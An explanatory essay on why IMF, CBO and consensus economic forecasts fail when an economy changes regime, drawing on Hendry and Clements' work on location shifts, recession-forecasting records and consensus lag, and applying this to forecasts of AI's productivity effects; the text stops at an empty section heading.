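# Why Institutional Forecasts Fail When the Economy Changes Regime, and What This Means for Forecasts of AI's Impact

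## What institutional forecasts are and what counts as a regime change

An institutional forecast is a set of numerical predictions about the economy that a public body or an organised panel of economists publishes on a regular schedule. Governments use these forecasts to plan taxes and spending, and central banks consult them when setting interest rates. Forecasters rely largely on past data, such as how spending has responded to interest rates or how fast output per worker has grown. A regime change is a lasting change in how the economy behaves, after which past relationships no longer predict it. When one occurs, forecasts from different institutions tend to be wrong at the same time because they draw on much the same history. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will bring such a change.

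### Who makes the forecasts, and how

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in difficulty, publishes its World Economic Outlook every April and October. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO) Frequently Asked Questions*, shorter updates appear in January and July, and the projections run two years ahead for some series and five for many others. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of the US Congress, forecasts ten years ahead because its economic forecast is used mainly for the federal budget projections. For example, the projection of wages and salaries is used to forecast income tax receipts (Arnold, 2018, *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast*). The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, does a similar job for the UK government's budgets.

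The committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its members' individual projections four times a year. The Fed's staff write a separate forecast, long called the Greenbook, which the public sees only after five years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys outside forecasters every quarter in its Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), and Blue Chip Economic Indicators publishes more than 40 private-sector forecasts every month. The average or median of such a group is the consensus forecast. In CBO's own comparisons, its past forecasts have been about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus. CBO's methods are therefore probably no worse than other forecasters', but comparing the two forecasts is little help in finding a mistake they share.

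*The WEO Forecasting Process*, a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes how the IMF produces its World Economic Outlook forecasts. A committee drawn from several departments first agrees on common assumptions about commodity prices, financial conditions and the largest economies, with help from a global econometric model (a system of equations that economists fit to past data). The economist responsible for each country combines those assumptions with local information and submits a forecast. A central team then checks that the country forecasts are consistent with one another. For instance, the world's current-account balances must sum to nearly zero, since one country's exports are another's imports. The round takes three to four months.

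The evaluators also surveyed more than 120 of the country economists about their methods. The economists used judgement, the national authorities' own forecasts, and spreadsheets of accounting identities much more widely than econometric models. The forecasts therefore depend less on extrapolating from equations than is commonly assumed. Past experience still shapes them, but much of it enters through people's sense of what is normal for a country, which nobody can re-estimate when new data arrive.

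CBO's method is more formal. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes two linked models. One projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, from the labour force, the capital stock and productivity. The other, a standard macroeconometric model, projects actual output. Staff apply judgement throughout. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO 2026) projects that the unemployment rate will reach 4.6 percent in 2026 and gradually fall back to 4.2 percent, the agency's estimate of its normal level, by 2032. It projects that inflation will return to the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in 2030. Forecasts of this type generally end at a long-run average, wherever they start.

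Institutional forecasts also need assumptions about policy. An institution's central forecast, called its baseline, usually assumes that policy will not change. For CBO, this means that current law stays in place, including any changes it already schedules. Betz cites a tax deduction with a ceiling of $40,000 in 2025 that drops to $10,000 after 2029. CBO does not intend its baseline to predict the actual budget, because Congress keeps passing new laws. If a tax cut in 2027 makes the deficit larger than the baseline, the forecasting method has not failed. The IMF's baselines depend on other kinds of assumptions. The projections in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) assumed a limited war, and the staff listed a longer or broader conflict first among the risks.

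Newspapers report the result as a single number. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gave the October 2026 forecast as world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026. The full October report, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), has a separate box on the risks around the baseline. CBO likewise aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A number in the middle of a range is useful for planning, but by construction it leaves out events that the forecaster considers unlikely, and most regime changes look unlikely beforehand.

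Every forecast also has an origin, the date after which its makers use no new data, and a horizon, the time from that date to the period they are forecasting. CBO's ten-year outlook of February 2026 had an origin of early December 2025, because it took account of economic developments up to 3 December and trade policy up to 20 November (CBO 2026). Anyone who consults it in December 2026 is using a forecast that includes no data from the previous twelve months.

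### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period. Real GDP strips out price changes, and "growth" in these forecasts nearly always means growth in real GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so output grows, roughly, by the growth in hours plus the growth in labour productivity. (CBO also uses a close relative, output per member of the labour force.)

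Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The usual calculation is

TFP growth = output growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours − α × growth in capital,

where α is capital's share of income, often about one third. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent. Labour productivity then grows by about 2 percent. TFP growth is 3 − 0.67 − 1, or about 1.3 percent, and the remaining 0.7 points of productivity growth come from the extra capital per hour. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, and errors in measuring output, hours or capital all end up in it.

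The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data centres raises the capital stock at once, whereas better ways of working would show up in TFP, perhaps much later. It also matters for CBO's long-run forecasts. According to Betz, the agency starts from a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years, then adds the effects of anything that differs significantly from that experience. If all 25 years counted equally, a one-percentage-point jump in TFP growth would raise the average by only 0.04 points after one year and 0.2 after five. The average is designed to move slowly so that noise has little effect on it, which means CBO has to add the effects of a real change separately.

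### Ordinary errors, failures and kinds of break

All forecasts have errors, but forecast failure means errors much larger than the model's past fit would lead one to expect. In January 2026 CBO (2026) projected real GDP growth of 2.2 percent over the year, and in its February slides the agency gave a roughly two-thirds chance that growth would be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. Growth of 1 percent would therefore be an ordinary miss. A result just outside the range would usually be ordinary too, because growth should fall outside it about one year in three even if nothing fundamental has changed. Several errors in a row in the same direction are stronger evidence of forecast failure than a large error in one year.

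Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For instance, two coefficients may shift in ways that cancel out, and a model with steady coefficients may start making large errors because the shocks to the economy have grown. Rossi advises tracking forecast performance over time instead of testing the parameters.

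Changes in the data come in several forms, and they call for different responses:

- An outlier is a single odd reading, after which the series goes back to where it was. CBO estimated that growth fell to an annual rate of 1.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when part of the US government shut down, and projected 2.9 percent for the next quarter as work resumed.
- A location shift is a sudden change in the average value around which a series moves. US inflation settled around a much lower average after the early 1980s than it had in the 1970s.
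- A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a series grows, as when American labour productivity slowed after 1973.
- The relationship between two variables may also change, so that one stops predicting the other in the old way. Inflation and unemployment are the classic pair.

A trend break in the level of a series is a location shift in its growth rate, so the same event can go by either name. Small trend breaks can add up to large differences over time. If productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, the difference in any single year is well within the usual forecast error, but after twenty years output per hour is 22 percent higher than it would have been.

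These cases look alike when a surprising number first comes out. One high inflation reading may be an outlier or the first month of a new average. A forecaster who mistakes a shift for an outlier will keep missing in the same direction. The opposite mistake builds a temporary disturbance into the forecast for every future year.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the first well-known argument that estimated relationships will change for a systematic reason. The usual illustration is the Phillips curve, an equation that predicts inflation from the current level of unemployment. In the data of the 1950s and 1960s, low unemployment tended to go with higher inflation, so a government could conclude that accepting somewhat more inflation would lower unemployment.

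The curve summarises decisions by people who had not yet experienced such a policy. Workers and firms set wages and prices partly according to the inflation they expect. If a government deliberately keeps inflation higher, they come to expect it and build it into their contracts, so the gain in employment fades while the inflation stays. The equation was therefore wrong about the new policy even though it described the past correctly. As Lucas wrote in a sentence Rossi quotes, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

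The 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, made the argument famous, and the forecasting record of those years broadly fits it. Rossi compares the SPF and the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts with actual inflation two quarters ahead. Both under-predicted inflation between 1970 and 1980, then over-predicted it for about two decades. This is not clean proof of Lucas's mechanism, because oil prices, which nobody had forecast, repeatedly pushed inflation up in the 1970s, and Rossi points to them when she describes the misses.

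Policy can spoil an equation in a second way, which Rossi takes from 2019 work by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up inflation, and does so well, inflation hardly moves and unemployment appears to have no effect on it. Similarly, a thermostat runs the boiler harder on cold days and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the records show no link between the boiler and the room's temperature.

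Lucas wrote about policy, but his premise applies more widely. People's decision rules depend on the conditions they face, so a lasting change in those conditions can alter the rules, whatever the cause. A technology that changed which tasks firms hire people to do would count as such a change. His argument gives a reason to expect old equations to fail afterward, but it doesn't provide a way to predict the change's size or timing.

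### Two kinds of AI forecast

People often confuse two kinds of forecasts about AI. Economic forecasts predict how much AI will add to growth or productivity and how it will affect jobs. Capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as how long a programming task they can complete unaided. One kind can be right while the other is wrong, because a system may be able to do a job years before many firms use it for that.

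In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth up to about the middle of 2026. They thought the recent pickup in US productivity probably came from causes older than generative AI. Use was growing fast, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They also note that AI appears to have the features of a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, and that such technologies add to productivity growth for many years. A small effect in 2026 is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument.

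According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, CBO's 2026 forecast assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points through 2036. People who expect AI to transform the economy will find that figure far too low, while those who think the recent pickup has nothing to do with AI may wonder why CBO included it.

We should therefore ask what any method for forecasting AI's impact would miss if AI changes the regime, and how much worse its forecasts would be if it corrected for a change that never came.

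The second cost is easier to estimate in dollars. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the productivity pickup reflects firms working off the surplus staff they kept during the pandemic. A Chinese summary of his paper, 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), gives the rule of thumb that each 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth changes the ten-year US deficit by about $300 billion. By that rule, CBO's allowance for AI is worth a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion deficit the agency projects for 2027 to 2036. That is similar in size to the effects of the alternative paths in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, which each add between $166 billion and $379 billion. Luck estimates that if the whole pickup faded, the government would borrow as much as $2.2 trillion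 more.

The possible gain from AI is of the same order. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports economists' estimate that faster productivity growth could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion, before offsets such as the cost of people living longer. A budget office that leaves its baseline unchanged may be wrong by about as much as one that raises it too far, but the errors have different consequences. Growth above the forecast gives the government money it did not plan for, while growth below it means the government must borrow to meet commitments it has already made.

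## How a shift in the average makes a sound model fail

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, have argued since the 1990s that the main cause of forecast failure is a location shift, a change in a variable's average. Such a shift can ruin the forecasts of a model that contained no mistake when its makers estimated it. They also argue that leaving something out of a model does little harm by itself, though people usually suspect an omission when an institution's forecasts miss in the same direction for several years.

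*Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) traces the textbook theory of forecasting to two assumptions, that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure hardly changes. If both hold, the model that fits the past best also forecasts best, and its past errors are a good guide to its future ones. Results from forecasting competitions repeatedly contradicted this theory, and Hendry and Clements started from that mismatch. Crude extrapolation often beat large econometric systems, and averaging several forecasts often beat any one of them. At the Norwegian central bank, simple rules that fit the data badly forecast better than the bank's own model up to a year ahead, though the model did better at three years.

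Clements and Hendry therefore assumed that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. They then worked out which kinds of model error matter.

### Why leaving out a variable does little harm

Suppose that a country's growth depends on credit conditions and energy prices. We can write the relationship in terms of distances from averages:

growth = average growth + a × (credit − its average) + b × (energy price − its average) + noise

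A forecaster who doesn't know that energy matters uses only the credit term, so the forecasts miss when energy is unusually cheap or expensive. The energy term averages zero by construction, so these errors also average zero as long as the average energy price stays the same. The forecasts are still less precise. If the noise and the missing term are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the typical error is about 1.4 points instead of 1.

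The forecaster's past errors were also about 1.4 points, because the energy term was missing then too. A margin of error calculated from them will therefore be about right, and the misses do not amount to forecast failure. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry 2005) proves more generally that a forecaster with less information makes less accurate but still unbiased forecasts.

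The proof requires the averages to stay constant, and the 1970s show what happens when they don't. Models of inflation that left out oil prices failed when oil prices jumped. Hendry points out that models that included them would have failed too, unless their users could have forecast the oil price. Including oil prices would have helped only after the jump, when a model with the new price would have got inflation right again while the others kept getting it wrong.

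### Why a location shift biases even a correct model

Take a country whose growth follows

y(t) = 2(1 − 0.5) + 0.5 y(t−1) + noise,

where y(t) is growth in year t, in percent. Average growth is 2 percent, and half of any departure from it carries over into the next year. After a year of 4 percent growth, for example, the equation predicts 3 percent, then 2.5, and so on towards 2. Suppose that the forecaster has this equation exactly right, including the numbers.

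Now average growth falls from 2 percent to 0, and nothing else changes. Once growth has settled at 0, the forecaster's equation predicts 1 percent for the next year, 1.5 for the year after and 1.75 for the third, whereas the best possible forecast is 0 for all three. A year later growth is again 0, so the equation gives the same three forecasts.

| Forecast origin | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
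|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | | |
| End of year 1 | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | |
| End of year 2 | | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Actual growth, ignoring noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

New data don't correct the forecasts, because the equation assumes that each zero is a temporary dip and that half of it will disappear within a year. The forecasts will stay too high until someone lowers the average of 2 in the equation.

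Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, derive the same result for the systems of linked equations that macroeconomists use. These systems are called equilibrium-correction models, and their forecasts always return towards a fixed long-run average. The average error one period ahead is −α × (the change in the long-run average), where α measures how strongly the variable moves back towards its average. In the growth example, α is −0.5 and the average has changed by −2, so the error is −1. Clements and Hendry show that the error is exactly as large for the forecast made one period later. Most standard forecasting models belong to this class, so switching from one to another usually doesn't solve the problem.

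Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, simulated a shift in a variable's average 1,000 times. In each run the variable behaved steadily for 94 periods. In period 95 a second variable began to affect it, and its long-run average began moving from 0 to 20. The forecasting model had been correct until then, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who kept the model unchanged under-predicted by about 4 in every later forecast.

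Re-estimating the model each period began to reduce the error only after two periods. Adding the second variable didn't help, even though it was the true cause. It had no effect in 94 of the periods in the sample, so its estimated coefficient stayed close to zero when the true value was now 1. A standard statistical test easily detected the break, so a forecaster would know that something had changed but have little idea what the new average was.

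### The parts of a forecast error

We can now write down the error in general. Let m be the average in the forecaster's model and r its carry-over coefficient (2 and 0.5 above). Let μ and ρ be the true values during the forecast period, and y the last observation. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, show that the error h years ahead, outcome minus forecast, is

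error = (1 − rʰ)(μ − m) + (ρʰ − rʰ)(y − μ) + accumulated noise.

- **(1 − rʰ)(μ − m)** is the gap between the true average and the model's average, multiplied by how far the forecast has returned to the model's average by year h. In the example the gap is −2 and the multipliers are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which gives errors of −1, −1.5 and −1.75. The last observation doesn't appear in this term, so the bias is the same after a boom as after a slump.
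- **(ρʰ − rʰ)(y − μ)** is the error from using the wrong carry-over coefficient, and its size depends on how far the economy currently is from its true average.
- **Accumulated noise** is the sum of the shocks between the forecast origin and year h. It averages zero, and nobody can remove it.

The first of these expressions also shows why the problem can be hard to detect in a slow-moving model. If the carry-over coefficient were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same fall in average growth would produce an error of only 0.2 points after one year, well within ordinary noise, but 1.3 points after ten years. An institution that judged such a model by its one-year forecasts would see little wrong with it.

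Now leave the average at 2 percent and change only the carry-over coefficient, from 0.5 to 0.9. After a year of 4 percent growth the old equation predicts 3 when the best forecast is 3.8. After a year of zero growth it predicts 1 when the best forecast is 0.2. The misses are 0.8 points in opposite directions, and they cancel over time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical one-year error rises to about 1.4 points, so the forecasts are worse but have no systematic bias. (Real data are less tidy. With a coefficient of 0.9, growth can stay above its average for years, and the errors would have the same sign throughout.)

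Hendry and Clements conclude that even quite large changes in slope coefficients have small effects on forecasts if the averages stay the same. But a government that used an old coefficient to estimate the effect of a tax change could be badly wrong while its forecasts looked fine, which is why Hendry and Clements treat policy analysis as a separate task from forecasting. The small effect of slope changes on forecasts also limits how much forecast failure the Lucas critique can explain. When people respond differently to policy, forecasts suffer mainly if the change also moves an average, as it did when workers in the 1970s came to expect higher inflation.

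Hendry and Clements list nine possible sources of forecast error. Six of them come from crossing two parts of a model with three things that can go wrong:

| Part of the model | It changes after the forecast | The model describes it wrongly | The estimate is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts and trends, which fix the averages | Bias, often large | Bias | Bias, if the estimate is persistently off |
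| Slopes on variables that vary around steady averages | Larger errors, little bias | Larger errors, little bias | Larger errors, little bias |

The other three are mistakes in measuring the data, larger shocks, and the build-up of errors over a long horizon. Measurement mistakes matter most in the data from which the forecast starts. If the latest growth figure is wrong by a percentage point, the resulting forecast error can look just like the effect of a shift in the average. Larger shocks and longer horizons make forecasts less accurate, but they don't make them consistently too high or too low.

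The ranking in the table depends partly on mathematics and partly on a judgement about which changes actually happen. Hendry and Clements support it with simulations and historical cases, but their account would have little to explain in an economy whose averages hardly moved. They concede that if averages stayed constant, well-specified causal models would forecast best, as the older theory predicted.

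### Hedgehog charts

If we plot the table above with actual growth as one line and each year's forecast as a thin line branching from it, we get a flat line with a row of identical bristles, all pointing up towards 2 percent. Castle and Hendry, in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, call such pictures hedgehog graphs. Their examples are the OBR's forecasts of UK productivity and the European Central Bank's forecasts of core inflation, both of which kept missing in the same direction long after the data had shifted.

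In both examples, the forecasters used their own judgement as well as equations, and this evidently didn't remove the bristles. Judgement can also produce bristles, since a forecaster who believes that productivity normally grows by 2 percent will keep forecasting a return to 2 percent, with or without a model.

In CBO's 2026 projections, unemployment and inflation both end at fixed long-run values. That isn't a flaw if those values are still right, but one forecast can't show whether they are. A pattern of errors only becomes visible over a series of forecasts, and by then the institution has been wrong for years.

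Whether the errors grow can also help identify the break. In the growth example, the one-year error is the same at each origin. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, treats a run of errors that have the same sign and grow from one origin to the next as the signal of a trend break. Suppose a model assumes that output always returns to a fixed trend line, and trend growth then slows by one percentage point. Output falls a further 1 percent below the old line each year, so the model predicts a stronger return to the line each time and its error grows. With annual data and ordinary noise, it could take several years to tell growing errors from constant ones.

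### When a change in dynamics moves the average

Slope changes are harmless only if the average stays the same. In the growth example, the average is the intercept divided by one minus the carry-over coefficient, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. When we raised the coefficient to 0.9 and kept the average at 2, we also assumed that the intercept fell from 1 to 0.2 at the same time. There is no particular reason to expect that. If the intercept stays at 1, raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts average growth to 2.5 percent.

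Castle and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, call this an induced shift, as opposed to a direct shift in the intercept. The effect can be large when a series is persistent. Their simulations start with an intercept of 5 and a coefficient of 0.9, which give an average of 50. Cutting the coefficient to 0.8 halves the average to 25, whereas cutting the intercept to 4 lowers it only to 40.

Induced shifts can also spoil forecasts made well after the break. In one simulated case, the coefficient drops from 0.9 to 0.4, which pulls the series down to about 8. The coefficient then returns to 0.9 five periods before the forecast. The long-run average returns to 50 immediately, but the series has only climbed to about 25 by the time of the forecast. The distance y − μ is large and negative every time, so the carry-over part of the error no longer cancels. A forecaster who correctly spotted both shifts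 in the average, but assumed that the dynamics were constant, would misjudge how fast the series was moving.

The historical evidence for this refinement is mixed. The paper fits an equation for UK unemployment to data from 1862 to 2009 and forecasts the next twelve years. Treating the break of the mid-1970s as a change in dynamics reduced the typical miss from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points. For UK wage growth from 2010 to 2018, the same procedure typically missed by 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for an equation that treated every shift as direct. But an equation that ignored the breaks did better than both, with a typical miss of 1.9 points.

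Ignoring breaks can help a forecast, partly because shifts left out of an autoregression (an equation that predicts a series from its own past) push the estimated carry-over coefficient towards 1. The multiplier 1 − rʰ then shrinks towards zero, and the model hardly returns to any average, right or wrong. A poor description of the past can therefore forecast well by accident. Such a case prompted the research. A simple equation for monthly UK GDP fitted the lockdown year of 2020 very poorly but then forecast well, while a version with seven added terms to capture the collapse fitted closely but forecast badly. That case turned out not to involve changed dynamics. It was better to treat two or three lockdown months as one-off events, which required knowledge of the pandemic rather than a statistical procedure.

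### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Breaks are too common to treat as freaks. Hendry puts them at roughly 15 percent of years for UK GDP since 1880. The ideal would be to see one coming, and Castle, Fawcett and Hendry set out what that requires:

1. The break is predictable, meaning that its causes come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has the information at the forecast origin.
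4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. The resulting forecasts are accurate enough to use, and come with a reliable measure of their uncertainty.

They illustrate the list with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The undersea earthquake that caused it had physical causes, and later research found that the stress in that part of the sea floor had been measurable, but nobody was using such measurements at the time. Once the earthquake had happened, the wave's arrival was predictable in principle, but the warning instruments already used in the Pacific had not been installed in the Indian Ocean. With such instruments in place, forecasters can use a physical model to predict when and where a wave will land to within a small margin.

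The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 meets fewer of the conditions. Some causes, including subprime lending and high leverage, were visible beforehand, but others, such as the huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, came to light only later. The crisis also depended partly on decisions that could have gone the other way. The US authorities arranged a merger for the investment bank Bear Stearns and then let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the economic data available in 2007. Even a forecaster with all the facts would have needed a model to turn them into a GDP forecast.

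Breaks are hard to predict partly because their causes often lie outside the data economists normally use. Castle and colleagues separate the regular forces, such as incomes and interest rates, from what they call break drivers, which may be laws, wars or new technology. In 1984 a British banking act allowed interest on current accounts, and people began to hold more money at the same incomes and prices. The act was public, but a model of money demand had no variable for it and no past episode from which to estimate its effect.

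This last problem is the hardest to get around, because a model can learn the effect of a trigger only from earlier cases. Castle and colleagues tested models that switch between regimes when some variable crosses a threshold. The models did well when breaks were moderate in size and fairly frequent. A simple linear rule was often better for large, rare breaks, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. Betting markets on future events are no obvious substitute. Castle and colleagues suspect that traders mostly assume, as economic forecasters do, that no shift is coming.

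If a trusted forecaster predicted a banking crisis and the government acted in time to prevent it, the forecast would appear wrong. The historical record may therefore understate how often people have foreseen breaks, though this seems unlikely to explain much of forecasters' poor record at predicting them. Castle and colleagues admit that they have "no positive and clear-cut economic examples to offer". The practical alternative is to adapt once a shift has begun, which reduces bias but makes forecasts noisier.

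### UK unemployment after 2008

A regime change need not make every forecast fail. UK output fell by about 6 percent in the recession of 2008 and 2009, and Castle and Hendry's one-quarter-ahead forecasts from an equilibrium-correction model missed both the fall and the recovery. Unemployment rose from about 5.5 to 8 percent, much less than earlier recessions suggested, and models estimated on earlier data forecast it without difficulty. In the early 1990s, a fall in output of only about 2 percent had raised unemployment from 7 to 10 percent.

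The UK unemployment equation in the 2024 paper suggests why. It relates unemployment to the long-term interest rate minus inflation minus real growth, a rough measure of how unprofitable it is to hire. When growth collapses, this measure rises and so does unemployment. But the Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.5 percent and bought large quantities of bonds, which pushed long-term rates down, and inflation stayed above target. The fall in real interest rates offset much of the fall in growth, so the combined measure moved far less than either part. Hendry calls this co-breaking, meaning that several series shift but some combination of them doesn't.

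Even without any allowance for past breaks, the equation's typical error from 2010 to 2021 was 0.67 percentage points, down from 1.06 points over the previous century and a half. That result alone would overstate a real forecaster's accuracy, because the equation uses the same year's interest rate, inflation and growth. But models that used only earlier years' data also did well between 2009 and 2014, which strengthens the case.

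Other things probably helped to hold unemployment down, including shorter hours, more self-employment and workers who accepted lower pay. None of these was in the models. Their effects must have roughly cancelled, and nobody in 2008 had reason to be sure they would. An equation that predicted unemployment from GDP growth alone forecast a large rise that never came, though it would have seemed sensible beforehand.

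## Why the consensus revises slowly

In ordinary years, the average of professional forecasts does well. *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026* (Gascon, 2025) found the forecasts for 2025 rather accurate. Averaging can also offset errors from models with an out-of-date average if other forecasters have noticed the change. But when the economy turns sharply, most forecasters miss in the same direction, and the consensus can take more than a year to catch up. Part of that delay is a defect, but part may be reasonable.

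### The record on recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which surveys economists at banks and consultancies, and the official forecasts came from the IMF. The paper counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12 percent. Most of these recessions were not regime changes, because growth usually recovers afterward, but there are enough of them to be useful evidence of how fast forecasters respond to a sudden change.

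| Date of forecast | Recessions the consensus missed | Recessions the IMF missed | Average consensus error in recession years (outcome minus forecast, points) | False alarms in the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | −5.9 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | −4.8 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | −2.0 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | −0.4 | 33 |

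In April of the year before each recession, the consensus pointed to falling output in only 5 of the 153 cases. Forecasters expected about 3 percent growth on average, roughly what they expected for any year. They began to cut their forecasts around the middle of that year. By October they had lowered them in 134 cases, but the cuts were so small that only 14 forecasts had fallen below zero. In April of the recession year, the consensus was still 2 percentage points too high on average, and it caught up only around December. The consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 fell month by month from about 3 percent in January 2008 to about −3 percent, close to the outcome.

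The IMF did no better, and its errors have a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private consensus. In forecasts made in October of the preceding year, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, though the difference was statistically significant in only 14.

The 153 recessions provide fewer than 153 independent tests because 40 of them happened in 2009, after a single global crisis. From 2008 on, the consensus predicted 5 of 83 recessions in the April before, compared with none of the 70 earlier ones. That is hardly an improvement. *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting* (Sinclair, 2020) similarly concludes that recession forecasts have not improved, although forecasting methods have changed over the decades.

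Forecasters missed booms too, which An and colleagues define as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus was about 1.5 points too low, so optimism alone doesn't explain forecasters' errors. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) covers 78 countries and finds that forecasts made a year ahead cluster around average growth. Forecasters apparently start from the average and wait for evidence. Whether or not they used an equilibrium-correction model, their forecasts are much the same as one would give.

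### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between forecasters. If every forecast contains a shared error with standard deviation c and an independent error with standard deviation s, the typical error of an average of N forecasts is √(c² + s²/N). If c and s are both 1 point, a single forecaster's typical error is 1.41 points. Averaging 4 forecasters lowers it to 1.12 and averaging 40 lowers it to 1.01, but adding more forecasters can never bring it below 1.

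*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports significant correlation between forecasters' errors in the SPF, the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly survey. Some of this correlation probably arises because forecasters all use the same official statistics, which come out late and are later revised. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), inaccurate early GDP figures cause serious difficulties for forecasters, but the problem is much smaller for inflation. Forecasters also estimate similar models on the same historical data.

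A location shift increases the shared part of the forecasters' errors. Suppose 40 forecasters all use the outdated equation from the earlier growth example, which still predicts 1 percent growth for the next year after average growth has fallen to 0. Each adds an independent personal judgement with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average forecast will be about 1 percent, give or take 0.16 points. Averaging cancels most of the personal judgements, but the error from the outdated growth average stays as large as it was for one forecaster.

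### Slow information and the revision test

The average forecast may also lag behind the news even when every forecaster reasons well. In theories of sticky information, forecasters update only now and then because updating takes effort, so they learn of a change at different times. In theories of noisy information, they follow the data constantly but can't tell how much of a new figure is signal, so they move their forecasts only part of the way.

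Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published the standard test in 2015. It regresses forecast errors on forecast revisions:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast of the same outcome) + noise

If forecasters had full information and the economy's structure were fixed, b would be zero, because their forecasts would already include any information in their own revisions. A positive b means that after forecasters raise their forecasts, outcomes tend to be higher still, so the revisions were too small. A negative b means that they revised too much.

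Suppose that 100 forecasters all expect inflation of 2 percent next year. News arrives that makes 4 percent the best forecast. Half of them update this quarter, which raises the consensus to 3 percent. The revision is +1 and, if inflation turns out to be 4 percent, the error is also +1, so b is 1. If half of the remaining forecasters update each quarter, the consensus reaches 3.5 percent next quarter and 3.75 percent the quarter after. In general, when a share λ of forecasters fails to update each quarter, b = λ/(1 − λ). Anyone who knew that b was 1 could have corrected the consensus by adding the latest revision to it again.

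Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, estimated a slope of 1.01 for inflation and 0.72 for output growth, using four-quarter-ahead SPF forecasts from 1970 to 2019. By the formula above, these slopes would require about 50 percent of forecasters to miss the news each quarter for inflation and about 42 percent for output growth.

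Coibion and Gorodnichenko concluded that forecasters are rational but short of information, though the slope alone can't establish this. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. Both can happen at once because forecasters may overreact to what they have noticed without responding to what others have noticed. Broer and Kohlhas point out that many theories, both rational and behavioural, are consistent with underreaction in the average forecast.

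The lag also depends on how far ahead people forecast. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, used consensus forecasts for 89 countries and found that revisions were too small at horizons of up to one year and too large at two years or more. On average, forecasters who raised a five-year growth forecast after good news should have raised it less. But the paper's rescaling removes each series' average error, so its test can't detect a long-run forecast that is always too high. Their example is US short-term interest rates, which forecasters over-predicted for most of the period from 1981 to 2019.

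### Smoothing and incentives

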